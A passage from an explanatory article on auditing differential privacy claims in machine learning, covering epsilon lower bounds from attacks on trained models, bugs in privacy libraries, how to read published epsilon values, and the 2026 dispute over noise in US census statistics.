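Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, then guesses that the record was present for 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. With a negligible δ, the estimate is ln(0.30/0.02), or 2.7. Because chance could have favoured the auditor, a careful auditor uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate, about 27%, and the highest plausible false-positive rate, about 3.1%. These rates give an ε of at least 2.2, with 95% confidence. This disproves a claim of ε = 1. It is consistent with a claim of ε = 4 but doesn't prove it, since a better attack might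 separate the models more clearly. With this many models, even a perfect attack could not establish a lower bound on ε above about 5.6.

Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, reported unusually good results from a variant of DP-SGD, including 98.7% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.07. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit of the variant's official code, using settings that claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and 100,000 on a version that differed in one picture. An attack designed to tell the two groups apart correctly identified 4,922 models. If the claim had been true, the attack should also have produced about 3,990 false alarms. It produced far fewer, and the auditors concluded that the code did not provide the claimed guarantee.

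Audits can now find smaller errors. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that can detect the error when the claimed ε is 1.27 but the true ε is 1.57. Older methods missed the error even when the true ε was 2.17. The new method also catches software that clips the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, a mistake that removes the privacy guarantee altogether.

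When the software is correct, audits show how much of the permitted leakage can really happen. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited models with a stated ε of 10, using only the finished models' outputs. They estimated ε at 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, and at about 7 on both when they trained on only 1,000 records. To get these estimates, they started training from the worst parameters they could find, which the proof allows but an ordinary developer would not choose.

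### Errors in privacy software

Auditing by training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, and a failed audit does not show where the mistake is. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, check the program's internal steps instead. They run the program on one dataset and save the output of every step that adds noise. Then they run it on a dataset that differs in one record, replacing the outputs of those steps with the saved ones. Everything that depends only on those outputs should be identical in both runs. If it isn't, the program is using private data somewhere without protection.

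For example, a program might set the range of permitted ages from the youngest and oldest people in the data. Removing one 104-year-old would change that range, and the difference would show up in the second run. The test also checks whether the input to each step that adds noise changed by more than the maximum the programmer declared. If a sum changes by 3 when the declared maximum is 1, the noise is too small.

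Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected the libraries' privacy guarantees. The libraries included Opacus, which many developers use for DP-SGD. A developer can therefore understand the theory and choose a sensible ε, but still not get the privacy guarantee for that ε.

### Reading a published ε

A smaller ε does not always mean more privacy, because δ may also differ. Kulynych points out in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that a procedure with Gaussian noise and ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8, and proposes reporting a single number, μ, instead. For a single noisy sum, ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵ requires a noise multiplier of about 0.76, while ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ requires more noise, with a multiplier of about 0.83.

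The privacy unit can matter even more. VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers one sequence. In 2022, Google announced a Spanish word-prediction model for its keyboard with an ε of about 9 for everything on one user's device. For somebody who contributed twenty sequences, simple group privacy would raise VaultGemma's ε from 2 to 40, so the keyboard's ε of about 9 is the stronger guarantee. Apple has used an ε of 4 for its emoji statistics, but for one report a day, which by simple addition comes to 120 over thirty days.

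NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), Special Publication 800-226, presents these questions as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top, correct algorithms and software in the middle, and security and the way an organisation collects its data at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if an intruder can copy the original records.

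### The dispute over the US census

The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 census, with an ε of 17.14 for data about people in the files used to draw voting districts. Even at that high value, users of the data complained about lost accuracy. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce barred the Bureau from adding noise to new published statistics. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), it may now protect privacy only by making figures coarser, for instance by rounding or grouping them, or by withholding them as a last resort. The order does not apply to training AI models.

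Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that many other researchers signed, argues that the order will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. In one example, two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and the Bureau publishes only totals to hide the individual businesses. Suppose the breweries employ 12 people in North Bend and 20 in South Bend, and the bottlers employ 5 and 8 respectively. The published totals include 32 for brewing, 28 for South Bend and 20 for publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler.

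The brewing and publicly owned totals add up to 52, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and those of each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 employees leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has exactly 12. With random noise in each total, the same calculation would give only an estimate, and ε would determine its accuracy.
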